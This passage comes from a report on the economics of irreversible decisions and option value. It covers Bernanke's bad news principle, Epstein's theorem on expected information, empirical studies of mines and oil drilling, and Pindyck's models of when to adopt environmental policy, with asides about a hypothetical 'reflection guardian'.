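One can check this rule against the widget factory. By waiting a year, the firm loses this year's sale of 100 but saves about 73 by paying the 800 later, so delay costs it about 27. If it builds now, there is an even chance that the price will fall and leave it with a factory that cost 800 but is worth only 550. The expected loss from building too early is half of 250, or 125 next year, which is about 114 in today's money. Waiting is worth the difference between 114 and 27, which is about 86 when calculated from the unrounded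 figures.

The good price doesn't enter this calculation. If it were 250 instead of 150, building now would be worth 800 and waiting would be worth 886, so waiting would still be better by 86. A higher good price doesn't give the firm more reason to build early, because the firm gets nearly all of the benefit either way. But if the good price stays at 150 and the bad price is 70 instead of 50, building now is worth 400 and waiting is still worth 386, so the firm should build at once. A small change in the bad price reverses the decision even though a large change in the good price has no effect on it, which economists call the bad news principle.

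Bernanke explains the difference in value between using an investment opportunity now and using it later. McDonald and Siegel, who appear to contradict him, explain the value of the opportunity as a whole. They say volatility raises that value because the investor gains from large upward movements and can ignore large downward ones. A higher price in the good outcome makes the right to build the factory more valuable, but it adds just as much to the value of building today, so it gives no extra reason to wait.

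Bernanke went further than the usual warning about net present value, concluding that an investor can be right to make an investment with a small positive present value while deferring one with an enormous present value. The second may have a worse downside that will soon become clear.

He was also interested in how this could cause a slump. In one of his examples, energy exporters form a cartel and nobody knows whether it will last. Firms in an importing country can turn their resources into machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they can't convert one kind into the other afterwards. Investment can collapse while firms wait to see whether the cartel lasts, even though in each period building machines seems better than leaving resources idle.

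The kind of uncertainty also affects when to stop waiting. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the value stays equally volatile forever, so the threshold never comes down. Bernanke considered an investor trying to learn a fixed fact, such as how often a favourable event occurs. He compared the investor's beliefs to an urn of black and white marbles, in which the share of white ones is the current estimate. Each period the investor adds a white marble after a good outcome or a black one after a bad outcome. With two white marbles out of four, one more good outcome raises the estimate from 50 to 60 percent. With fifty out of a hundred, it raises the estimate to only about 50.5 percent. As the urn fills, each outcome changes the estimate less, and the investor becomes more willing to commit.

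A reflection guardian would face both kinds of uncertainty. Whether a moral view is correct looks more like a fixed fact, if there are moral facts, so the guardian's threshold should fall as arguments accumulate and new ones make less difference. How much a future population will want something is more like the price of copper, and centuries of study wouldn't settle it. A guardian that treated every question like the price of copper would keep its threshold too high for too long.

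### When part of the cost can be recovered

So far we have assumed that the firm loses its whole investment if things go badly. As with Treich's dam, it would have no reason to wait if it could always get all its money back, but it isn't obvious how quickly the case for waiting weakens as more of the cost becomes recoverable.

Suppose the widget firm can sell its factory next year if the price falls. If it can get back the full 800, building now is worth about 414, which is better than the 386 from waiting. Building now is the better choice only if the firm can recover more than 740, so it should still wait if it would lose even a tenth of its money on the sale. A partly irreversible action can therefore call for the same decision as a fully irreversible one, even if undoing it costs fairly little. The 740 threshold would be lower with a cheaper factory or a smaller fall in the price.

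Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly worked out the general case in *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), which considers a firm that can buy or sell equipment at any time but sells for less than it pays. The firm does best to buy more equipment when the return on an additional unit rises to an upper threshold, sell some when that return falls to a lower threshold, and do nothing in between. If the buying and selling prices are the same, the two thresholds coincide and the firm adjusts all the time. As the resale price falls, the lower threshold falls too, and a firm that could get nothing for its equipment would never sell.

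Current conditions alone therefore don't always show what a firm should do. Two identical firms facing the same prices may be right to have different amounts of equipment, because one bought during a boom and the other never did. Similarly, under a reflection guardian, one society might be right to keep a technology that another in the same conditions would be right not to introduce.

### Whether firms behave this way

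To find out whether firms do what they should under the theory, economists have mostly studied mining and oil, where investments are hard to reverse and product prices are public.

In *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995) studied 60 major investments in capacity that 38 firms made in Canadian copper mines between 1961 and 1980. For each investment, they also included up to six preceding years in which the firm could have invested but did not, for a total of 355 observations. They estimated volatility from copper prices up to each date, and it averaged about 14 percent a year. From this and interest rates, they calculated how far the price should have been above a mine's average cost before its owner expanded. This margin averaged between 43 and 100 percent, depending on how they treated risk.

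That markup is what the theory recommends, not something Harchaoui and Lasserre observed. They tested whether changes in it affected the price at which firms invested. There would have been no effect if firms had followed the ordinary net present value rule. They found a clear effect in all three versions of their model and rejected the ordinary rule. If firms had followed the theory exactly, they would have invested at a price 1 percent higher when the recommended markup was 1 percent higher. The three estimates of this increase in price were about 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 percent. The first two were imprecise enough to be compatible with 1 percent, but the third was not.

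So the mine owners paid attention to volatility, and may even have reacted to it more strongly than they should have. The evidence that they followed the theory's formula is weaker, since an estimate of 1.7 passes the test mainly because it is imprecise. The sample also includes only mines whose owners eventually invested, so it can't show whether other owners waited too long and never built anything. In the journal version, Harchaoui and Lasserre (2001) added simulations in which copper prices tend to return to a normal level, and concluded that their results held.

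Their model also assumed that a mine is ready as soon as its owner decides to build it. Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, accounted for construction time, using the opening dates of copper mines in the United States. They found that uncertainty encouraged firms to open new mines and lowered many of the prices at which they went ahead, contrary to the standard prediction. A firm that waits for a high price before it starts to build may find that the boom is over by the time the mine is ready. If it starts early, it can sell into a boom, and it can often cut its losses by stopping work if prices collapse. Delay therefore costs more when prices are more volatile.

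This is a serious exception to the idea that uncertainty favours waiting. The bad news principle depends on the firm benefiting from good news almost as much if it waits as if it invests now. That isn't true when a project takes many years to build. The exception would apply, for example, to a guardian that blocked work on a defence against asteroids until astronomers had found an asteroid heading for Earth.

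Oil wells are much quicker to complete than mines, and the standard prediction does well for them. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, found that when the expected volatility of the oil price rose, firms in Texas cut back their drilling by about as much as the theory recommends. A firm that ignored changes in volatility would have lost a significant amount of money. Drilling followed the volatility implied by the current prices of options on oil futures more closely than it followed the volatility of past prices, so firms seemed to be looking ahead. Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, used weekly counts of American oil rigs since 2012, a period in which hydraulic fracturing became widespread, and also found less drilling when the oil price was more uncertain.

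### Opening and closing gold mines

Gold mines allow a test of the two thresholds. An owner can shut a mine when gold is cheap and reopen it later, but both steps cost money. An owner who follows the theory will therefore keep an open mine running at some prices too low to justify reopening a closed one.

In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. They searched news stories and company reports for the reason behind each closure, to separate mines that had run out of ore or flooded from those whose owners blamed the gold price. They counted 86 closures for economic reasons and only 10 reopenings.

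The price of gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993. Over the same years, the share of usable mines that were closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few owners reopened their mines. After accounting for prices, costs and other conditions, Moel and Tufano found that a typical mine had a 91.5 percent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, but only a 16 percent chance if it had been closed.

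The theory predicts this, but we would also expect it from managers who dislike change. Moel and Tufano acknowledge that anything that makes a manager reluctant to close a mine, including the unpleasantness of laying people off, has the same effect in the model as a high closing cost. The strong tendency of mines to stay as they are therefore can't show that their owners were calculating the value of an option.

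Volatility is a better test, because a manager acting only out of habit would have no reason to respond to it. The theory predicts that when the price is volatile, the owner of an open mine should be more willing to keep it open, and the owner of a closed mine should be less willing to reopen it. Moel and Tufano found the first effect, though it was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in volatility raised the chance that an open mine would stay open from 91.5 to 94 percent. The second effect was in the predicted direction but too weak to distinguish from chance, which isn't surprising with only 10 reopenings.

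The model was also somewhat useful for prediction. Moel and Tufano estimated it on data up to 1996, then used it to predict which mines would be open in 1997. It correctly identified 78 percent of the mines whose status changed.

The theory does not explain some of what Moel and Tufano found. A firm with several mines was more likely to keep a given mine open if its other mines had low costs, although the mine's own prospects were no better. They considered whether neighbouring mines might share equipment, but the costs of mines in other states mattered just as much as those of mines nearby. They suspect that the cause is how firms allocate money internally, and that a profitable company can afford to put off an unpleasant decision. This is some evidence that a guardian might not apply a threshold consistently, since even commercial firms with good data and a strong interest in the result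 seem not to have done so.

### Investors in the laboratory

Laboratory researchers can calculate exactly when each person should stop waiting because they set the volatility, the hazard and the cost themselves, whereas researchers in field studies have to guess what the decision maker knew. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) had people watch the value of an investment move randomly, as in McDonald and Siegel's model, and choose when to pay a fixed cost for it. The opportunity could expire at any moment. They varied the conditions so that the correct threshold was sometimes only a little above the cost and sometimes far above it.

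When the correct threshold was low, people invested close to it on average. When it was higher, they invested too early, though they still waited longer in the conditions that called for more waiting. They improved with practice and were approaching the correct thresholds by the last 20 rounds.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, has more detail on how the 69 participants learned over 80 rounds each. They responded too little to differences in volatility and in the hazard rate, but they did respond to losing money. After investing too early and regretting it, they reliably waited longer the next time. Their reactions to missing an opportunity were stronger on average but varied much more from person to person. Simulations suggested that people who kept learning in this way would end up close to the correct threshold without working it out.

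This may explain how a Texas oil company could act as the theory recommends even if nobody there has read it, since a firm that drills many wells gets plenty of feedback. But the finding is discouraging for decisions that can't be repeated. People in the experiment were at first too eager in the cases where patience was worth the most, and they corrected themselves by making the mistake many times when little was at stake.

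People can also wait too long. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019), in *Learning to hesitate*, ran an experiment in which participants could choose between options at once or gather more information about them first. They gathered too much information when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap, losing between 10 and 25 percent of their potential earnings. They seem to have adjusted too little to the cost of waiting, much as Oprea's participants adjusted too little to volatility and hazard. A guardian with the same habit would act too soon when delay did almost no harm and wait too long when it did real harm.

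## Checking whether expected information calls for more caution

The 1974 theorems concern an authority that develops either a whole site or none of it. Many irreversible choices are instead about how much to do, such as how many hectares of a wetland to drain or how much carbon dioxide to emit this decade. In these choices, expecting better information can be a good reason to do more of the irreversible thing now.

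New information is no use to an authority that has developed its whole site, because it has nothing left to decide. A planner who drains part of a wetland still has a later decision to make, and new information will help with it whether they have drained a little or a lot. The irreversibility effect holds if the information is worth more after draining a little than after draining a lot, which is often but not always true. The economist Larry Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed how to work out the direction of the effect.

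### What makes one source of news better than another

Epstein used the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which one source of news is more informative than another if every decision maker would do at least as well with it, whatever their options and payoffs. In the earlier example, one site survey is right 80 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Anyone with the better survey can imitate the worse one by reversing one report in six at random, so nobody has a reason to prefer the worse one. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. For example, one survey may find every valuable site but raise many false alarms, while another raises none but misses some valuable sites. The better choice then depends on which mistake does more harm.

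A more informative source makes people's later beliefs vary more without changing their average. If the odds start even, the first survey will leave the planner either 80 or 20 percent sure that the site is valuable, and the second will leave them 70 or 30 percent sure, so both average 50 percent. The planner is equally uncertain today in both cases, which differ only in how much the planner expects to learn before the next decision. Epstein found that reducing today's uncertainty instead can have the opposite effect on the decision.

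### Epstein's theorem

Suppose a planner can drain any number of hectares of wetland, and nobody can restore them. In the first period, once the planner has drained *X* hectares, draining another is worth 11 − *X*. In the second period, a further drained hectare is worth *z* − *X*, where *z* is equally likely to be 10, if people turn out to care little about wetlands, or 0, if they care a lot. The planner would therefore like to end up with 10 drained hectares in the first case and none in the second.

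A planner who expects to learn nothing treats *z* as 5 and should drain 8 hectares at the start. The last of these brings in 3 in the first period and loses 3 in the second. Suppose instead that the planner will learn *z* before the second period. If *z* is 10, they would drain that last hectare later anyway, so draining it early loses nothing. If *z* is 0, draining it early loses 8. The average loss of 4 is more than the first-period gain of 3, so the planner should start with fewer hectares, about 7.3.

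Epstein's theorem generalises this reasoning. The marginal future payoff is the change in the best expected future payoff when one commits slightly more today, and it depends on what one will believe by then. The argument has four steps:

1. The decision maker commits up to the point where today's gain from the last unit balances the average marginal future payoff over everything they might come to believe.
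2. A more informative source spreads those beliefs out around the same average.
3. If the marginal future payoff is concave in beliefs, meaning that its graph bends downwards like an arch, spreading the beliefs out lowers its average. This is Jensen's inequality again.
4. The last unit then loses more in future than it gains today, so the decision maker should commit less.

If the marginal future payoff is convex (its graph bends upwards), the news raises its average and the decision maker should commit more. If the graph is a straight line, the news makes no difference. If the graph bends upwards in some places and downwards in others, whether to commit more or less depends on the details of the news.

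For the wetland, the marginal future payoff is the smaller of zero and *E*[*z*] − *X*. As the planner's estimate of *z* rises, this payoff rises in a straight line to zero and then stays flat. Because the graph bends downwards there, the planner should start smaller when expecting to learn more about *z*.

News has no effect if it can't move the planner across the corner. Suppose a poor survey could only move the estimate of *z* from 5 to 4 or 6. A planner who had drained 8 hectares would regret the last one after either report, with a loss of 4 or 2 respectively. The average loss would still be 3, so the best start would still be 8.

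### When the future depends only on what remains possible

The wetland planner's payoffs are separable across periods. The first-period payoff depends only on how much land they drain in that period, and the second-period payoff depends only on the total drained by then. Draining land in the first period affects the second only by ruling out smaller totals.

Epstein showed that the irreversibility effect holds even when the choice is a matter of degree, provided that payoffs are separable, returns diminish in each period and the decision can't be reversed. In one of his examples, a planner converts farmland to highways and can never convert it back. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of farms and roads, the less land they should pave now. In another example, a firm can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one. The more it expects to learn about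 the market before the later date, the smaller its early order should be, despite the lower price.

### When people can undo the action at a cost

The effect becomes less reliable once restoration is possible. Suppose the planner can restore drained land for 3 a hectare. If they expect no news, they should still drain 8 hectares. If they expect to learn *z*, they will lose nothing on the last hectare when *z* is 10 and only the restoration cost of 3 when *z* is 0. The average loss falls from 3 to 1.5, so they should start by draining 9.5 hectares instead of 8.

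The result is different if draining is worth much less at first, say 3 − *X* for a further hectare instead of 11 − *X*:

| First-period value of a further hectare | Restoration | Best start without news | Best start with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 − *X* | impossible | 8 | 7.3 |
| 11 − *X* | 3 a hectare | 8 | 9.5 |
| 3 − *X* | impossible | 3 | 2 |
| 3 − *X* | 3 a hectare | 3 | 2 |

In the last two rows, the planner drains so little that they would never restore any of it. With 2 hectares drained and *z* equal to 0, the second hectare loses 2, which is less than the 3 it would cost to restore. The option to restore therefore changes nothing, and the best start is still smaller when news is expected.

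With a constant unit cost of restoration, then, expected information lowers small initial commitments and raises large ones. Mäler analysed this case but mistakenly stated the reverse. Epstein's theorem depends on how the marginal future payoff curves as beliefs change, whereas Mäler looked at how it curves as the commitment grows. Correcting the mistake doesn't undermine Mäler's suggestion that a result of this kind might explain why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty justifies larger cuts in greenhouse gases.

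Whether news lowers the best start depends on how much restoration costs and how that cost changes with each hectare restored. In the first example, news lowers the best start if restoration costs more than 6 a hectare and raises it if restoration costs less. The irreversibility effect returns if the cost starts near zero and rises with each hectare restored, as Mäler also found. For example, if the first hectare costs about 1 to restore, the second about 2 and so on, news lowers the best start from 9 to 8.8.

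The prospect of learning more can affect an action people could never undo and one they could undo at moderate cost in opposite ways, favouring a smaller start in one case and a larger start in the other. So a reflection guardian could be wrong to assume that the second action calls for less of the same caution.

### When today's action changes later payoffs directly

Spending money is irreversible, and it both limits what one can choose later and leaves one poorer. Epstein considered someone who divides their wealth between three periods and doesn't yet know what return their second-period savings will earn. Whether the prospect of news about that return makes them save more at first, to keep their options open, depends on their relative risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike proportional swings in consumption.

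Suppose someone has 100 and doesn't discount the future. First-period savings earn no interest, and second-period savings either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. With a relative risk aversion of ½, they should save about 71.9 at the start if they expect no news, and 73.8 if they will learn the return before their second decision. With a relative risk aversion of 2, they should save 71.1 without news and 70.3 with it. With a relative risk aversion of 1, expecting news doesn't change how much they should save at the start.

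News has two opposing effects on saving. It makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more. It also makes the saver better off later on average, which is a reason to spend more today. The second effect is larger when relative risk aversion is above 1.

The real cause, however, may be unwillingness to shift consumption between periods rather than risk aversion. In the usual utility function, one number sets both, so someone who dislikes risk must also dislike uneven consumption over time. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, ran simulations with a more general function that separates the two. News never lowered the savings of people who were very willing to shift consumption, however risk-averse they were, but it could lower the savings of people who were unwilling to do so, even if they had little aversion to risk.

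Narain and colleagues regard this failure as a special case, since analysts normally add up an investment's discounted benefits. That fairly describes how people assess a dam or a factory, but it is less convincing for a decision that affects the living standards of whole generations, because a large gain for one generation may not make up for hardship in another.

Narain and colleagues also defended the irreversibility effect in a case that Epstein had found ambiguous. A firm buys machines first and hires workers later, when it knows more about the price of its product. The prospect of better information may lead it to buy more machines or fewer. They measured the firm's flexibility by the range of output it could still produce. If workers can easily replace machines, owning fewer machines leaves a wider range, and if they can't, owning more does. On this measure, the prospect of better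 information always moves the firm towards flexibility. The effect therefore holds, but it is less useful as advice, because the firm has to work out which choice keeps more options open before it can follow the rule.

### Prudence and pollution

Pollutants that accumulate also change later payoffs directly. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether expected scientific progress is a reason to use less of a possibly harmful substance now. In their model, society uses an amount *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second. A fraction *δ* of the first amount remains in the environment, and each unit present does an unknown harm *x*. The second-period payoff is

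*v*(*c*₂ − *x*(*δc*₁ + *c*₂)).

Better science has two opposing effects on how much society uses now. Society can adapt to what it learns, which makes it better off on average and gives it less reason to hold back now. But because it will use a lot after good news and little after bad news, its future well-being also becomes harder to predict today. People who are prudent, in the economic sense that they set more aside when their future becomes riskier, will respond by using less now.

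Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces use today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, so the condition is *P* ≥ 2*A*. For the utility function in the savings example, with relative risk aversion *γ* and consumption *c*, *A* is *γ*/*c* and *P* is (*γ* + 1)/*c*. The condition therefore requires *γ* to be at most 1, the same threshold as for the saver.

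The condition is sufficient for that function and for a wider family that includes it. It is also sufficient if the risk is small or the harm can take only two values. Otherwise, whether expected information calls for more or less caution can depend on the particular risk and the particular news. People also may not meet the condition. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of *γ* from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30.

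They then added irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the substance faster than it decays. When *P* is at least 2*A*, irreversibility gives a further reason to use less. They simulated a case in which the harm is either 0.8 or 1.15 and 90 percent of the substance remains. With *γ* at ½, the prospect of news that would shift the odds from even to 70–30 reduced the best first-period use from 10 to 4 if society could remove the substance, and to less than 2 if it couldn't. With *γ* at 2, the prospect of news increased use if removal was possible. If removal was impossible, slightly better news reduced use in some parts of the range and increased it in others.

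Narain and colleagues object that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a particular piece of news may indeed call for caution even when the condition fails. But if *γ* is above 1 and removal is possible, the marginal future payoff is convex throughout, so by Epstein's theorem more informative news never reduces use.

### Global warming

In the 1990s, several economists argued that governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions more if they expected to learn more about the damage. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that this doesn't follow even in a very simple model. When they adapted an empirical model of warming to include uncertainty, learning and irreversibility, the prospect of better information made the best current cuts smaller for most parameter values.

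The irreversibility effect may be weak here partly because, in models of this type, irreversibility means only that emissions cannot fall below zero. That limit matters only if governments might later want to take more gas out of the air than they put in. Gollier and colleagues thought this unlikely. They expected the real difficulty to be making very deep cuts after emitting too much, which would be painful but would not require emissions below zero.

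Spending on equipment to cut emissions is irreversible too. Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, included both kinds of irreversibility in a two-period model. The best early investment in cutting emissions was lower when equipment costs were sunk, and higher when gases never left the atmosphere or when the risk of damage grew with the stock of gas. In their numerical results, sunk costs had a much stronger effect than either of the other two factors.

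These models show how learning and irreversibility change the best level of early cuts. That level may be high to begin with if the expected damage is large, so none of this implies that early cuts should be small.

### Whether people respond to the prospect of news

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, tested the effect on students. The students first chose a portfolio, which determined how much flexibility they would have in a later investment decision. Rauchs and Willinger varied how much information the students could expect before that decision. They report that students who expected more information chose less irreversible positions, as Henry's result predicts, and that the data strongly support the effect.

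This is evidence that people understand the value of keeping options open, but not that they calculate it. In a companion article, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) concluded that the effect is also compatible with behaviour that doesn't maximise expected utility. Someone who always kept more options open when news was coming would do well in this experiment, but the same habit would be a mistake for the saver with a relative risk aversion of 2, or the planner who could restore land cheaply.

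### When better information makes failure more likely

In all these cases, better information never leaves the decision maker worse off, even when it leads them to commit more. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, argues that greater precision can make a permanent collapse more likely, so people may be right to choose a less informative signal.

A bank run illustrates the mechanism. Suppose depositors think there is a 60 percent chance that their bank is sound, and will withdraw their money if that falls below 50 percent. A run would destroy the bank permanently. Without news, nobody runs. Then suppose an auditor publishes a report that is right 80 percent of the time. The report has a 44 percent chance of being bad, and a bad report lowers the depositors' estimate to about 27 percent, so they run. Publishing the report therefore raises the chance of collapse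 from zero to 44 percent.

This result assumes that failure is permanent and yields nothing afterwards, that people switch abruptly to a dangerous action when their beliefs cross a threshold, and that their beliefs start on the safe side of it. If depositors began with only 40 percent confidence, they would run without the report, while a good report, which also has a 44 percent chance, would save the bank. The result also depends on Kirk judging success by survival alone, so that an unsound bank counts as a success if it stays open with its depositors' money inside.

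Kirk also makes a stronger claim, that survival is least likely when information is most precise. The bank is a counterexample, because a perfectly accurate report would cause a run only if the bank was unsound. With that report, the probability of a run is 40 percent, compared with 44 percent for the imperfect report. Kirk's example of two investors in a fragile enterprise contains an error. As the noise in their signals disappears, the chance that they abandon a sound enterprise falls to zero, but Kirk calculates that it approaches one.

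Another of Kirk's examples is a colonial ruler who decides how heavily to tax a colony and how closely to monitor unrest. The ruler can't lose on average from better monitoring, because they could ignore what they learn. But they might still make a revolt more likely by using the information to take profitable risks. So Kirk's argument applies mainly to news that reaches many people, any of whom could respond irreversibly. A guardian that published its findings during a long reflection would face this danger if it couldn't block every such response.

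### A checklist

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives a general test. The irreversibility effect holds if information is worth more to a decision maker who has kept more flexibility. If the wetland planner can't restore land, learning *z* is worth 2.25 after draining 7 hectares and 1 after draining 8, so expecting to learn it favours draining less at first. If the planner can restore land for 3 a hectare, learning *z* is worth 6.25 after draining 7 hectares and 7.25 after draining 8, so expecting to learn it favours draining more at first.

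Where nobody can calculate these values, the following questions help:

- **Is the choice all or nothing, with no way back?** If so, expected news can only favour waiting, provided that it arrives whether or not anyone acts.
- **If the choice is a matter of degree, does today's action affect the future only by limiting later choices?** With diminishing returns and no way back, the effect then holds.
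- **Does the action also make people richer or poorer later, or leave something harmful behind?** The effect may then fail, especially if people are unwilling to trade well-being in one period for well-being in another.
- **Would bad news lead people to undo part of the action?** If they could do so at a moderate, constant unit cost, expected news may favour a larger start.
- **Does the cautious option also sink money or close off choices?** One then has to compare both kinds of irreversibility, and the one that gets less attention may matter more.
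- **Does whoever receives the news also control the irreversible action?** If other people can react to it, better information may itself bring about the loss.

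## Counting the losses that delay and prohibition cause

So far in this report, waiting has mostly been the choice that people could revise later. But refusing or postponing an action can also be irreversible, as with climate change, so irreversibility can be a reason to act as well as a reason to wait.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing effects of irreversibility on when a government should adopt a policy. The sunk cost of a policy is a reason to wait, because a government that acts now may later learn that the problem was minor. The lasting damage that the policy prevents, which Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both, so it can lead a government to act too soon or too late.

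### Pindyck's two-period model

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears naturally each year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. A government can permanently end the emissions for $2 billion, none of which it can recover. At a discount rate of 4 percent, ending them now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion. The ordinary rule therefore favours acting now, with a net gain of $0.5 billion.

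Now suppose the government will learn in ten years whether the damage per ton will be $10 or $30 a year from then on, with equal probability. If it waits, it will adopt the policy only in the $30 case. Compared with acting now, waiting has one advantage and two drawbacks:

- The government keeps its $2 billion for now, and there is only an even chance that it will have to spend it in ten years. This saves $1.330 billion on average.
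- Factories pollute for ten more years, which does damage worth $0.824 billion, much of it after the ten years are over.
- If the damage turns out to be $10 a ton, the factories go on polluting forever. Allowing for the even chance of this case, that costs another $0.419 billion.

The drawbacks add up to $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by about $87 million. That margin is small for a $2 billion policy, and modest changes to the figures can reverse the decision. The last row below extends Pindyck's calculation, and the other rows are his.

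| Assumptions | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Lost by waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| The government can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Later damage is $10 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 1.395 | Act now |

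The second and third rows show that the two irreversibilities have opposite effects. The case for acting now is stronger when the pollutant lasts longer, and when the government can recover most of the policy's cost. With the starting figures, the government should act now if it could recover more than about 75 percent of the cost.

The fourth row illustrates what Pindyck calls the "good news principle". Spreading the possible damage from $10 or $30 to $0 or $40 makes waiting much more attractive, even though it makes the worse case worse. This is Bernanke's bad news principle applied to a policy instead of a factory. A government regrets having acted only if the news is good, meaning that the pollution turns out to be nearly harmless.

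A more severe worst case can change the decision if it raises the average damage. Pindyck kept the average at $20 by improving the better case whenever he made the worse one more severe. In the last row, only the worse case changes, so the tons that factories emit during the ten years do more harm on average, and the government should act now. With the better case fixed at $10, acting becomes the right choice once the worse case exceeds about $36. A government that has just discovered a new danger is usually in the position shown in the last row, because the discovery has raised its estimate of the average damage as well as its uncertainty.

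The size of the cut matters too. If the first tons cost less to eliminate than later ones, the government can choose a partial cut. In one of Pindyck's examples, eliminating the first ton costs $4,000, and waiting is better by $68 million. If the first ton costs $1,000, acting now is better by $76 million. But he allows the government only one cut. Even in the $4,000 example, eliminating about 4,000 tons a year would be worthwhile whatever the government later learned. A government that could cut twice should therefore make at least that reduction now and wait until it knows more to decide on the rest.

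### Which irreversibility is larger

Studies of climate policy in the 1990s and early 2000s typically found, as Fisher and Narain did, that sunk costs mattered more than lasting damage. When Pindyck let the government act at any date, the benefits of acting had to exceed the cost by a multiple like McDonald and Siegel's, more than two for his main set of figures. Pindyck (2006) explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that this is because adopting a policy commits society to a large expense and a whole future path of emissions, whereas a short delay adds only a short period's emissions.

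Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, object that pollution persists in Pindyck's models but its persistence creates no option value. They add that value by assuming that emissions can never fall below zero, so society can't quickly remove pollution it regrets. If controlling pollution is cheap, society should still pollute more than it would without either irreversibility, because it can rely on adopting the policy later. If control is expensive enough, society should pollute less. They conclude that people who ignore both irreversibilities may pollute too much, the opposite of the earlier finding.

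Pindyck's explanation is also weaker if there is a tipping point, a level of accumulated activity beyond which a lasting harm, or a lasting rise in its probability, sets in. A short delay may add few emissions, but they could still cross that level. In the two-period example, waiting was better by $87 million. If ten more years of pollution added a 1 percent chance of a lasting loss with a present value above $8.7 billion, acting at once would be better for the government.

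However, the extra chance has to come from the pollution. Pindyck's survey describes a model by Clarke and Reed (1994) in which a catastrophe permanently reduces welfare to zero. If the hazard rate is the same whatever people do, they should pollute more, because they have less of a future to protect. They should pollute less only if the hazard rises fast enough with the stock of pollution.

Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, model the sunk cost of policy and a tipping point together. They examined whether the economic irreversibility is still often the larger one when either a critical level of damage or a random event can trigger irreversible harm. Their example was a biological invasion, which Sims describes in a seminar abstract as the spread of Asian carp into Lake Michigan. The results suggest that policy disputes may persist because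 people disagree about how irreversible the damage is and what counts as precaution. A government can be cautious by acting earlier or by acting more strictly, and it may not be best to do both.

The claim that the economic irreversibility is often larger therefore comes from models, most of which leave out catastrophes. Models that include them tend to yield stricter policies, but Pindyck notes that their designers mostly assumed the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence. The results for carbon dioxide cannot settle which irreversibility is larger for a new technology.

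### What belongs on the cost side of delay

Pindyck's survey counts forgone income among the sunk costs of protecting nature. If a government keeps a ski resort out of a wilderness, people permanently lose the wages and enjoyment it would have provided. This is correct if the protection is permanent, but if the government can lift it next year, people lose only this year's wages, an ordinary loss from delay. A refusal becomes irreversible when the opportunity expires or nobody can repeal the rule. Sims lists "political inflexibility" beside sunk costs as a source of economic irreversibility.

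A decision maker considering waiting should therefore count the benefits people forgo, the harm that continues in the meantime, the chance that the opportunity will expire, and the chance that the rule will outlast the reason for it.

Suppose a health authority can release a modified mosquito that would spread through the wild population and stop it from carrying malaria. Nobody could recall it. There is an 80 percent chance that the mosquito is ecologically harmless, in which case its lasting benefits are worth 100. Otherwise it does lasting damage of 150. In five years, a study will show which case is true. Counting only these lasting effects, releasing now is worth 80 − 30 = 50. Waiting, and releasing only if the study finds the mosquito harmless, is worth 80.

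Delay also causes losses. Over the five years, an immediate release would let people earn 8 by farming land that they currently avoid, and would prevent illness worth 12. If the authority waits, there is a 10 percent chance that the opportunity will disappear, perhaps because a neighbouring country withdraws its consent. The authority also needs a legal ban to prevent releases during the study, and there is a 10 percent chance that legislators will never repeal it, even if the news is good.

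| Running total after including | Release now | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting effects | 50 | 80 |
| Farm income forgone | 58 | 80 |
| Illness that continues | 70 | 80 |
| The chance that the opportunity expires | 70 | 72 |
| The chance that the ban is never repealed | 70 | 64.8 |

None of the four losses would change the decision alone, but together they do. An analyst who considers each one separately and dismisses it as too small can easily miss this. If the possible damage were 200 instead of 150, however, releasing now would be worth only 60, and the authority should wait despite all four losses.

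The first two costs, forgone income and illness, are easy to count twice. If healthier people earn more because they can farm more land, their extra income should be counted under only one of the two. Both costs grow with each year of waiting, but the last two depend on the length of the delay differently. The chance that a ban becomes permanent may depend more on how the legislature wrote it than on how long it lasts, so a short ban is not necessarily safe.

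### When somebody else can use the option

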